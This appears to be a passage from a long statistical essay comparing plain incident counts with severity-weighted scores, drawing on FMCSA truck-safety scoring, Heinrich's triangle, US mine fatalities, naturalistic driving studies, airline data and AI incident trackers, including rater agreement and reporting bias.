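The system as a whole picks out riskier companies. In the agency's 2014 test, companies flagged in at least one category later had a crash rate 79% higher than active companies flagged in none. But a system with much cruder weights would probably also pick out riskier companies.

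### Two outside reviews

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned whether the data could support such detailed weights. In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), it examined about 750 regulations and found that 593 were each violated by fewer than 1% of companies. Violations of only 13 of the rest had some link with crashes in at least half of GAO's tests, and only two had a substantial and reliable link in every test.

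Data on some violations are scarce. FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022) reports that inspectors found drug and alcohol violations in only 0.14% of driver inspections. At that rate, a typical company with 20 inspections has about a 3% chance of having even one. Almost every company therefore has none on record, and a company that has one may just have been unlucky.

The other regulations may still be useful as warnings. GAO tested regulations one at a time, while the agency had fitted its weights to groups of them, partly to get around this problem. But GAO's finding makes it doubtful that anyone knows whether a rare violation should have a weight of 4 or 7.

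GAO also objected that many companies the system labelled high-risk went on to have no crash. This is weaker evidence against the system, because most truck companies are small. In the agency's later test, flagged companies had about 7 crashes per 100 vehicles over two years. At that rate, a company with 10 trucks would average 0.7 crashes in two years and have about an even chance of having none.

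The National Academies' 2017 review objected that the weights relied too much on expert opinion and not enough on data. It proposed replacing them with item response theory, a method for estimating a company's underlying safety level from its pattern of violations.

### The trial of item response theory

The agency withdrew other planned changes so it could run a small trial of the proposed method, according to Safe Home Alabama's *FMCSA Outlines New Data Model to be Tested in September*. The agency finished its study in 2019 and decided not to adopt the method.

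FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) gives two reasons: the model was too complex, and it couldn't accurately identify which companies needed intervention. A February 2023 notice explained that the model tended to pick out small companies that had few inspections and did little driving. Investigating these companies would prevent few crashes, even if the model rated their safety correctly.

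Only seven commenters on the agency's plans mentioned the decision, and five supported it. The American Trucking Associations said it was important to be able to explain the scores to drivers and companies. The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed with the decision and suggested running the model alongside the existing system. This seems reasonable, because a model too complicated for issuing warnings could still help check the simpler scores.

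In the study, the agency used a related method, *factor analysis*, to find out which violations tend to occur at the same companies. Companies with drug and alcohol violations also tended to have violations for unsafe driving, especially reckless driving. Maintenance violations split into faults that a driver could spot by walking around the truck and faults that usually take a mechanic to find. The agency used both results to redraw its categories.

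The agency also tried adjusting for differences between states in how often police inspect trucks and record violations. Truck companies had long complained that their scores depended on where they drove. The agency concluded that the adjustment did not help it identify high-risk companies.

### When one fault becomes several violations

Anyone who replaces severity weights with a count has to decide what to treat as one event. If two companies' trucks have the same brake problem, one inspector may record a single violation for defective brakes, while another records separate violations for a leaking connection and a worn adjuster. A plain count would make the second company look twice as bad.

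The system's list of violations has also grown, from about 650 at first to 959 a decade later. FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology* puts the number of codes at more than 2,000. More codes give inspectors more ways to record the same fault, so a count could rise even if trucks were no less safe.

The agency's solution was to sort 973 violations into 116 groups and count each group at most once per inspection. Breaking both the 11-hour driving limit and the 14-hour limit on the working day would count as one violation instead of two. Grouping also limits how many points an inspection can produce, so the agency no longer needs the cap of 30.

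FMCSA scored companies with and without the groups, using 2017 data and no severity weights. Duplicates made little difference overall, as the two versions flagged 97% of the same companies. Agreement was 99.9% for unsafe driving but only 92% to 94% for vehicle maintenance and hazardous materials, probably because one mechanical fault or badly packed load can break several rules. Duplicates could matter more in a log where only some operators split their incidents into many entries.

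### The test of severity weights

In its main test, the agency scored companies on their violations from September 2016 to September 2018, then counted their crashes over the following 24 months. It compared three ways of weighting violations, all with the redrawn categories. The table shows the later crash rate of the companies that each version flagged for violations, leaving out the category for past crashes.

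| Weights | Later crashes per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|
| Every violation has a weight of 1 | 6.71 |
| Every group of violations has a weight of 1 | 6.74 |
| Every group has a weight of 1, or 2 if it includes a serious violation | 6.95 |
| All companies nationally | 5.00 |

In the third version, a violation is serious if it led to an out-of-service order. For unsafe driving, a serious violation is one that can disqualify a commercial driver, such as reckless driving or speeding by at least 15 miles per hour.

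Companies flagged without severity weights had a crash rate 34% above the national rate. For companies flagged by grouping the violations and doubling the weight of the serious ones, the difference was 39%. FMCSA concluded that giving every violation its own weight "was not as important as noting that the violation occurred".

This is good evidence for simple weights, but not for ignoring severity. Doubling the weight of serious violations produced 0.21 of the total gain of 0.24 crashes per 100 vehicles, which is why the agency chose the third version.

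The new weights may also reflect severity better than the old ones. On the old scale, most of a violation's weight depended on which rule the company had broken. Except for unsafe driving violations, the new weight depends on how bad the inspector judged the problem to be. If two trucks break the same brake rule, but one has a slight fault and the other is too unsafe to go back on the road, only the second gets a weight of 2.

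For unsafe driving, the weight still depends on which rule was broken, but the choice of which rules get a higher weight looks less convincing. Following too closely gets a 2, which fits the evidence from California drivers. Failing to give way and ignoring a traffic signal get a 1, although they were among the best predictors of at-fault accidents in British Columbia. Truck companies may differ from ordinary drivers, but the agency could easily test a higher weight for these violations.

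### What the test leaves out

The table omits the old 1-to-10 weights, as well as the weights from regression and item response theory that the agency also tested. It compares only three simple methods, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the agency would lose by giving up detailed weights.

The document also allows a rough comparison of detailed and simple weights. The existing system, with its detailed weights, flagged companies with a later crash rate of 7.08. A version with redrawn categories, grouped violations and weights of 1 or 2 flagged companies with a rate of 7.18. Both rates are higher than those in the table, presumably because they include companies flagged for past crashes. Dropping the detailed weights did not visibly worsen the predictions, although the other two changes could have hidden a small loss.

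The table also has no confidence intervals. The version with a rate of 7.18 covered 87,734 crashes. If crashes were independent, this rate would typically be wrong by only about 0.02, so the gain of 0.21 from doubling the serious violations is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the number of crashes. But the real uncertainty is larger, because a few companies with huge fleets could move the average by crossing a threshold.

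The kind of truck a company runs may affect these results more than chance does. The test measured crashes per vehicle, and a tractor-trailer on long routes covers far more miles than a local delivery truck. In 2019–20, companies that mainly ran tractor-trailers or coaches had 8.31 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 2.53 for other companies. A rule that ignored violations and flagged every company that mainly ran tractor-trailers or coaches would have done better than all three versions in the table. Some of the apparent benefit of the scores, and of the new weights, could come from flagging more long-distance companies.

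A separate test of the driver fitness category shows how this can happen. The agency began comparing tractor-trailer and coach companies only with one another, and all other companies only with one another. The later crash rate of flagged companies was 0.38 higher than under the old method in the first group, 0.08 higher in the second, and 0.47 higher overall. The overall gain was the largest because the new method flagged more companies from the group that crashes more often. The agency did not publish separate results for the two groups in its test of severity weights, so the same effect can't be ruled out there.

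### Why the overall crash rate rose by 10%

The agency's headline result is that companies flagged by the revised system would have a crash rate of 7.77 instead of 7.08, an increase of 10%. This increase is much larger than the effect of the weights because it reflects all of the changes combined.

Most of the increase came from raising the thresholds for driver fitness and hazardous materials by 10 percentiles, because neither category was closely related to crashes. This removed 463 companies with a crash rate of 4.15, and the rate for the remaining companies rose from 7.19 to 7.77. These figures imply that the 463 companies had about 16% of the flagged companies' vehicles and about 9% of their crashes, despite being less than 1% of the companies. The agency raised the average crash rate by no longer flagging a few large fleets with fairly good records. That may be sensible, but it is unrelated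 to severity weights.

A higher crash rate among flagged companies is also not always better. When the agency split vehicle maintenance into two categories, the rate fell from 8.06 to 7.47, but the flagged companies had 34% more crashes in total because there were more of them. An agency with enough investigators might prefer the split.

Another change addressed sudden jumps in the percentiles. Under the existing system, one extra inspection can move a company into a different comparison group and raise its percentile by 20 or more. Between December 2020 and January 2021, there were 261 cases in which a company's percentile got worse by more than 10 points even though its score had improved. The revised system blends the percentiles from neighbouring groups. For example, a company with nine inspections that would be in the 51st percentile among companies with five inspections and the 73rd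 among those with 13 gets the 62nd, because nine is halfway between five and 13. This removed all 261 jumps but raised the crash rate of flagged companies only from 7.18 to 7.23. The change is still worth making, because managers can't learn much from a percentile that gets worse when their company's score improves.

### Differences between categories

In the existing system, the category a company was flagged in made far more difference than any change to the weights.

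| Category | Companies flagged | Later crashes per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 12,786 | 10.32 |
| Past crashes | 8,822 | 9.77 |
| Working hours | 23,493 | 8.54 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 18,764 | 8.06 |
| Hazardous materials | 490 | 6.55 |
| Drugs and alcohol | 805 | 5.51 |
| Driver fitness | 2,313 | 3.75 |

Drug and alcohol violations are among the most blameworthy in the log, but companies flagged for them crashed only slightly more often than the national average of 5.00. The agency attributes this to how rare the violations are. It plans to move them into the unsafe driving category, where they can count toward a company's score instead of forming a separate ranking.

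Companies identified by their unsafe driving had a slightly higher crash rate than those identified by their past crashes. This is encouraging for organisations that have many incidents but few accidents. However, the difference may be partly due to mileage, which the system adjusts for only roughly.

These differences also limit what the test shows about counting. Even with every violation weighted 1, the system kept its categories separate, with different thresholds. The test did not include a combined total in which an out-of-date medical certificate counts as much as speeding. The result supports counting similar violations together, which is more cautious than counting everything in the log.

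### Objections and the delayed launch

In 2023, the agency asked for comments on its plans. Several trade associations agreed with dropping the 1-to-10 scale but worried that two weights were too few to separate minor violations from serious ones. One commenter argued that the new weights would show which companies had the most violations rather than which ones deserved attention.

FMCSA replied that badly managed companies have patterns of violations across the categories, however serious each violation is. This is the usual argument for counts, that minor and severe incidents have common causes. The agency also said that, of the three simple methods, weights of 1 or 2 had identified the companies with the highest crash rate. The trade associations wanted a scale with more steps, and none of the three methods had one, so this comparison doesn't answer them.

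The truck company Roehl Transport suggested a weight of 0 for paperwork violations that don't contribute to crashes. But in California, tickets that carried no penalty points still helped to predict accidents, which is a reason for caution. A company that can't keep its paperwork in order may be careless about other things too. The agency could settle the question by rerunning its test without these violations.

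The agency approved the revised system in November 2024, with small changes to the groups, and promised to announce a launch date later. It had apparently not launched the system by early October 2026, since no reports of a launch had appeared. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* lists the revision among the agency's plans, and the methodology FMCSA issued in June 2026 still has the 1-to-10 weights, the extra 2 points for out-of-service orders and the cap of 30.

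The evidence for the new weights therefore comes only from records made when companies were trying to improve their scores under the old weights. Once the new weights take effect, companies will have less reason to concentrate on violations that used to have a weight of 10 and more reason to avoid out-of-service orders. The agency will need to repeat its test to find out whether the new weights still work as well.

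## Whether minor events foretell disasters

Most crashes in the driver and truck studies were ordinary, and fairly similar to the offences and violations that came before them. Many organisations want to use their logs to predict much rarer events, such as explosions or plane crashes. Counts and severity-weighted scores can do this only if the logged incidents share causes with the disasters, and safety specialists have argued since the 1930s about how often they do.

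### Heinrich's triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, concluded that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, report that he analysed about 50,000 incidents. Nobody can check his ratio, because the original data are not available and his categories were vague. It is also unclear whether the incidents came from one company or a whole industry.

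People who cite the triangle often confuse the claim that the ratio of minor to major events is constant with the claim that sites with more minor events later have more major ones. Suppose ten factories log 3,000 near misses and 10 major injuries between them, a ratio of 300 to 1. Five of them could have had 600 near misses each and no major injuries, while the other five had two major injuries each and no near misses. The industry's ratio would match the triangle's, but a regulator who inspected the five factories with the most near misses would visit none of the factories that had major injuries.

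An organisation can use minor events as a warning if sites with more of them are usually more dangerous, even if the ratio of minor events to disasters varies.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Operators restarting a unit had pumped too much flammable liquid into a distillation tower. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into a vent stack and out into the open, where its vapour caught fire.

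BP's injury rates had been falling before the explosion. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken this as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions at its American refineries. Injury rates mostly reflect events such as falls, cuts and strains. A company can reduce those with handrails, gloves and reminders to take care, but these measures don't prevent a tower from overflowing.

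The refinery did have relevant warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the tower's level had risen too high in most start-ups over the previous five years, and that the same vent stack had released flammable vapour several times since 1994. Most of these events hurt nobody, so a score based on actual severity would have given them little or no weight, and counting injuries such as broken wrists more heavily wouldn't have helped.

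### Incidents on the path to the accident

An accident usually needs several things to go wrong in sequence, and the sequence can be called its causal path. If path j begins r_j times a year and all the remaining safeguards fail with probability q_j, then

expected accidents = Σ r_j q_j

An incident is informative if it helps to estimate r_j or q_j for a path that contributes much of the total. For explosions, an overfilled tower is evidence about r_j and a broken alarm is evidence about q_j, but a sprained ankle in the car park is evidence about neither.

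Incidents on other paths add noise to the total. Suppose sites average 10 incidents a year on the path to an explosion and 90 on other paths, and that each site's true rates typically differ from these averages by 30%, independently of each other. A count of only the explosion-path incidents then has a correlation of 0.69 with the site's true rate of such incidents, while a count of all incidents has a correlation of only 0.10. Weighting explosion-path incidents ten times as heavily as the others raises the correlation to 0.58, which is still lower than if the others were left out. Weighting the other incidents more heavily makes the score worse than the plain count.

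The calculation assumes that the two rates are unrelated, which will often be wrong. A company that neglects training may have more sprained ankles and more overfilled towers. Incidents of one kind can then predict accidents of another, as zero-point tickets helped to predict crashes in California. But the link depends on the shared weakness, and it can disappear if managers work only on preventing sprained ankles without improving training.

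### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They compared each mine's incidents in one year with whether anyone died there the next year, which happened in 668 cases. The table shows how much each extra incident multiplied the odds of a death. The last column adjusts for other types of incident and hours worked, and gives 95% confidence intervals.

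| Incident in the previous year | On its own | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
| Injury needing medical treatment only | 1.19 | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

Each of the four types predicted deaths on its own, but much of this was due to mine size. Mines that later had a death had averaged ten times as many lost-time injuries as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked. After adjustment for mine size, only disabling injuries and near misses still clearly predicted a death.

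The unadjusted figures give the most severe injuries by far the heaviest weight. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses would raise the risk as much as one disabling injury. This is too many, because odds ratios multiply. At 1.08 per near miss, 25 near misses are enough to exceed the 6.63 for a disabling injury. The adjusted figures imply that one disabling injury carries as much weight as roughly 16 near misses, with a wide margin of error. The weights don't rise steadily with severity in either column. An injury that led to lost working days was no better a warning than one that needed only treatment.

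Yorio and Moore then measured severity differently, by adding up the lost and restricted days at each mine. This total is a severity-weighted score, with each injury weighted by the number of days it caused. After they adjusted for hours, mines with 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds of a death in the next year of mines with none, and mines with more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds. Mines with 1 to 16 days had no higher odds than mines with none.

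A mine can reach 100 lost days through many small injuries or a few severe ones, so Yorio and Moore also tested the average number of lost days per incident. Mines averaging more than 10 days had 1.64 times the odds of a death. The case for plain counts partly depends on the assumption that every operator has the same mix of minor and severe incidents, and this result is evidence against it. Yorio and Moore chose the cut-offs after trying various groupings on the same data, which tends to exaggerate the differences. They also didn't test a single total count, so the study can't show whether lost days predict deaths better than a count does.

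*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) uses the same records, so it is not an independent replication. But it includes the causes of each type of incident, so readers can check whether minor and fatal events arise in the same way.

| Cause | Near misses | Lost-time injuries | Permanent disabilities | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | under 1% | 10% | 15% | 29% |
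| Machinery | under 1% | 11% | 24% | 19% |
| Slips and falls | under 1% | 25% | 3% | 10% |
| Dust explosions | 4% | under 1% | under 1% | 9% |
| Roof falls | 73% | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| Handling materials | under 1% | 34% | 46% | under 2% |

These figures rule out a constant ratio. For each death from the same cause, there were about 45 lost-time injuries from powered haulage and about 50 from roof falls, but more than 3,000 from handling materials. The mix of causes therefore largely determines the ratio for the whole industry. Near misses per death vary even more. There were about 240 for each death from a roof fall, but fewer than one for every two deaths from powered haulage. Mines must report a roof fall that hurts nobody, but the list of reportable events has no equivalent for a truck that narrowly misses a worker, so the official count leaves out almost all near misses from powered haulage,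 the industry's leading cause of death.

The results for injuries fit the idea of a shared path reasonably well. Haulage and machinery caused 48% of deaths, 39% of permanent disabilities and only 21% of lost-time injuries. Disabling injuries predicted deaths after adjustment, but lost-time injuries did not. However, almost half of the disabling injuries came from handling materials, which rarely killed anyone.

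Yorio and Moore suggest that near misses predicted deaths because about three-quarters of them were roof or face falls that could easily have killed someone. This explanation fits poorly with the causes of death, since roof falls caused only 9% of deaths. Roof falls also happen only in underground mines, where dust explosions and other hazards may be worse too. Nearly half of the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, and the model adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine. Near misses may therefore have identified dangerous kinds of mine rather than badly run ones. Comparing underground mines only with one another would help to settle this, but there may be too few deaths for a clear answer.

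Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths by some unknown proportion, but their study did not follow mines that tried this. A mine that prevented every injury from lifting and carrying would cut its lost-time injuries by about a third, but its trucks would be as dangerous as before. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and one of Heinrich's best-known critics, similarly argues that cutting minor incidents doesn't reduce severe injuries in proportion.

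### Near-crashes on the road

Incidents should be most informative when they include every step of an accident except the last. Researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded about a year of everyday driving. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compared 68 of the crashes with 760 near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or swerve nearly as hard as the vehicle allowed to avoid a collision.

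Each additional near-crash was associated with 1.23 times as many crashes for the same driver, so a driver with five more near-crashes than another could expect about 2.8 times as many crashes. The crash and near-crash counts cover the same period, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast. Guo and colleagues also found that crashes and near-crashes had about the same number of contributing factors, such as drowsiness or icy roads, and that no factor appeared only in crashes.

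There were about 11 near-crashes per crash overall, but this ratio varied more than chance would explain with traffic density, road surface and whether the road was straight. Across different kinds of weather and road surface, the numbers of crashes and near-crashes were almost perfectly correlated. This correlation is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because people do most of their driving on dry roads in good weather, so both numbers would be highest there even if the two kinds of event had little in common.

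Drivers took some evasive action in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues don't regard this difference as a problem, since a driver's reaction is not itself a risk factor. But a driver who never looks up from a phone can crash without reacting, and near-crashes may under-represent such crashes. Consistent with this, every factor Guo and colleagues tested looked less dangerous when they combined near-crashes with crashes than it did from crashes alone, although the larger sample made the estimates more precise.

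Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, reanalysed the same recordings with statistical methods designed for rare extremes. They found a severe discrepancy between crashes in which the car hit the vehicle in front and near-crashes in which it almost did. They attributed this partly to the crashes, concluding that crashes of this type in the study had little relevance for improving safety. One reason may be that the study counted any measurable contact at any speed as a crash. A near miss on a motorway could easily be closer to a fatal collision than a bump in a car park is.

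Researchers have since tried grading near-crashes by severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used 2,000 near-crashes from a much larger American study, each rated by hand for severity. It concluded that near-crashes can stand in for crashes of moderate and high severity, but that their validity for extreme crashes still needs work. So the evidence is weakest for the crashes people most want to prevent. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking as a sign of dangerous stretches of road, cites earlier research to point out that whether a substitute is good enough also depends on its purpose. Near-crash data could correctly identify a dangerous junction and still give a wrong estimate of how dangerous phones are.

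### Airlines with few fatal crashes

The strongest evidence against using minor events seems to come from airlines. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang measured an airline's safety by the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. They added up the proportion of passengers killed on each flight and divided by the number of flights. A crash that killed 20% of the passengers counted as 0.2, and one that killed all of them counted as 1.

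They then compared this risk with non-fatal events per 100,000 departures at major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996.

| Non-fatal events included | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death risks, and the link became more negative as the events became more severe. Barnett (1997), in *World Aviation Safety Data*, had already presented these correlations and noted that removing minor events made the indicator worse. This result is a problem for severity weights as well as for counts. It also doesn't fit the idea that minor events and disasters share a causal path. If they did, the "serious" group should have predicted fatal crashes better than the full set of events, because it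 leaves out turbulence, minor accidents in flight, and accidents at the gate or on the ramp, which are unlikely to have much in common with fatal crashes.

But the comparison provides only weak evidence. It used the same years for both measures, so it didn't test whether non-fatal events predict later deaths. It also included few airlines. With ten, for example, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The differences between −0.10 and −0.34 could easily be noise.

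Fatal crashes were also so rare that luck dominated the death risks. The large, long-established American airlines had a total of 15 fatal accidents on domestic flights from 1987 to 1996. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others, but in the previous decade it had been about a fifth of theirs. If all the airlines were equally safe, Barnett and Wang calculate, there was still an 11% chance that the unluckiest would have done as badly as USAir, so there may have been no real differences in safety for incident rates to predict. Even if the airlines' true rates typically differed by 30%, and they averaged 1.3 fatal accidents each over the period, a perfect measure of safety would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with their fatal accidents.

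*Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a report from the 1990s on what safety data the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should publish, found "little or no statistical evidence" that incidents, inspections or enforcement actions predicted an American airline's accidents. It also noted that airlines may fix the problems inspectors find, so a useful warning might not show up in such a test. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. More complete reporting could account for some of the increase.

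A single incident can still show how a disaster could happen, even if an airline's total number of incidents doesn't predict accidents. In *Risk-based Classification of Incidents*, Greenwell, Knight and Strunk describe a near-collision between two Boeing 747s over China in June 1999. Because the altitude system on a Korean Air cargo plane was damaged, its collision warning device instructed the pilot to climb, straight towards a British Airways plane carrying 419 people. The planes passed within 600 feet of each other. Every safeguard had failed, and British Airways officials thought the planes would probably have collided if their navigation equipment had been more precise. The official British report was three pages long because nobody was hurt, while the report on a 1997 Korean Air crash in Guam that killed 228 people was 212 pages long.

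The Guam crash had a mild warning too. Years earlier, the FAA had disabled a system there that alerted controllers to planes flying too low, because it gave too many false alarms. An evaluation noted before the crash that the system was disabled. A disabled alarm causes no immediate harm, and in an annual count it is one entry among many. To judge its importance, an analyst has to ask which accident it makes more likely and how many safeguards are left, as the NRC does for nuclear plants.

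## How reporting and rating errors distort both measures

The comparisons so far mostly assumed that the log was accurate. In practice, people miss incidents or don't report them, and they disagree about how severe an incident was. Missing reports of minor incidents distort counts more than severity-weighted scores, while wrong severity ratings mainly distort the weighted scores. An organisation with a poor log therefore needs to know whether missing reports or wrong ratings are the bigger problem.

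### Three reasons for a count to rise

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three things that an uncorrected count mixes together: how often harmful events happen per unit of exposure, how much exposure there is, and how likely people are to notice and report an event. If f_k is the true rate of incidents of class k, E is the exposure and r_k is the share of those incidents that reach the log, then

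expected n_k = E × f_k × r_k

Doubling E, f_k or r_k doubles the count. Dividing by exposure removes E but leaves f_k × r_k, so an incident rate can still double just because people report twice as much.

A severity-weighted score has the same flaw within each class, but severe events are usually harder to miss or ignore, so r_k tends to be higher for them. Suppose an operator has 320 minor incidents and 5 severe ones a year, and its staff report 30% of the minor ones and 80% of the severe ones. The log then shows the 96 minor and 4 severe incidents used in earlier examples. Now suppose the operator shortens its reporting form and staff start reporting 60% of minor incidents, while everything else stays the same.

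| Measure | Before | After | Rise | Rise as a multiple of typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 100 | 196 | 96% | 9.6 |
| Score with a weight of 10 | 136 | 232 | 71% | 4.3 |
| Score with a weight of 100 | 496 | 592 | 19% | 0.5 |

A manager relying on the count would see overwhelming evidence that safety had become much worse, even though only the reporting form had improved. The score with a weight of 100 barely changes, but it would also barely change if minor incidents really doubled.

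Heavy weights make the score more sensitive than the count to unreported severe incidents. If staff report three of the five severe incidents instead of four, the count falls by 1%, but the score with a weight of 100 falls by 20%. Heavy weights also give people a reason to hide severe incidents, because leaving one out lowers the score as much as leaving out 100 minor ones.

### How wrong grades change the weights

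Suppose raters wrongly grade a share a of minor incidents as severe, and a share b of severe incidents as minor. If a minor incident should get 1 point and a severe one w points, the average points they actually get are

minor: 1 + a(w − 1)

severe: w − b(w − 1)

With w = 100, a = 2% and b = 25%, a minor incident gets about 3 points on average and a severe one about 75, so the actual ratio is about 25, not 100. If every operator's raters make these mistakes at the same rates, the errors narrow the gap between minor and severe incidents and add some noise, but the score may still predict accidents better than a count.

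Differences between raters do more damage. With these error rates, the operator's log of 96 minor and 4 severe incidents scores 587 on average. An identical log from another operator, whose raters grade 4% of minor incidents as severe instead of 2%, scores 777, about a third more. Minor incidents are so common that wrongly upgrading even a small share of them adds many to the severe class. At 2%, about two in five incidents graded severe are really minor.

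### How often raters disagree

Researchers often measure agreement on ordered grades with *quadratic weighted kappa*:

κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the grades, so confusing grades 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as confusing grades 1 and 2.

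In a small test described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of 10 incidents and graded each for 10 types of harm. Their kappa was only 0.31, meaning their squared disagreements were 69% as large as chance would produce. They agreed more, with a kappa of 0.56, on which risk level of the EU's AI Act applied. MIT suggests that differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and scales that require judgement all contributed to the disagreement. The 100 pairs of harm grades came from just 10 incidents and two people, so the true level of agreement could be quite different.

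In *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), two reviewers agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.70 on 52 social media posts about AI misbehaviour. Their 0-to-9 scale mainly graded how strong the evidence was. The posts included both clear examples and posts with no real evidence. It is easier to get a high kappa on such a varied sample, so the higher figure doesn't prove that their scale was better.

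Both projects use language models to grade incidents because there are too many for people to read. In the test on posts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with the reviewers' consensus. In MIT's test, several models matched or beat the two reviewers' agreement on harm, but that agreement was only 0.31. The models' main advantage is consistency, because a grader that repeats its mistakes distorts comparisons less than several graders who each make different ones. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues ran nine models three times each on the same posts, each model's agreement with itself was between 0.81 and 0.98.

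Replacing the model that grades incidents, or changing its instructions, can change every grade at once. *Incident Tracker* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the MIT project replaced its 0–10 harm scale with a 1–5 scale and regraded every incident. The project plans to regrade them all again with a newer model. Regrading every incident is the right approach because a trend that mixed old and new grades would partly measure the change of grader.

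### Media reports and mandatory reports

The incidents in MIT's tracker come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Abraham and colleagues tested how well the database reflects real events involving self-driving cars. They chose these cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year.

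The database recorded up to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, so they shared about 1.5% of their variation. News stories can appear long after a crash, but shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.199, which chance could still explain. (Abraham and colleagues compare 85 months, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.)

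They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion", according to the level and trend of each series. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. For categories like these, kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The robotaxi company Cruise shows how the state's collision records and the incident database can move in opposite directions. In October 2023, Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. Incidents in the database rose over the next six months as press coverage surged, but the increase could be due to chance.

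Still, the comparison probably makes the database look worse than it is. The database includes incidents outside California and cases involving Teslas with a human driver in charge, which Abraham and colleagues set aside when they later interpret the data by hand. It also records only about 0.6 incidents a month on average. If the true monthly rate typically varied by half its average, even a perfect measure of risk would have a correlation of only about 0.36 with the monthly counts. A fairer test would compare only the collisions of driverless cars in California in both records.

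Incident counts also depend on how many miles the vehicles drive. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly over time, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. This may well be right, but the fall could be chance (p = 0.274), and some of the incidents happened outside California.

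### A severity trend that depends on two grades

Abraham and colleagues then compared a count with a severity-weighted score for all 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

| Grade | Weight | Incidents | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 17% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% |

They report no clear trend in the count, which rose by 0.006 incidents per month (p = 0.775, where p is the probability that chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong). The score rose weakly, by 0.011 points per month (p = 0.078). They conclude that incidents may be becoming more harmful even though their frequency is stable.

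The grades are too crude to support this. Because 96% of incidents are graded negligible or minor, the score is mostly a count with weights of 1 and 3, plus three incidents with higher weights. Only one of those three, the Cruise accident, involved a self-driving car injuring somebody. The other two were an incident involving the Waze navigation app during a wildfire and a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

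The grades don't reflect the worst physical harm. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and a fatal Uber crash in 2018 were not graded severe, or even substantial. Abraham and colleagues suspect that the grades, which come from a field about national security, reflect regulatory or social impact instead. Regrading just these two crashes as severe would change the score's trend from a rise of 0.011 points per month to a fall of about 0.005 (an estimate from the published dates and weights), because both happened in the first half of the period. Chance could easily explain that fall too.

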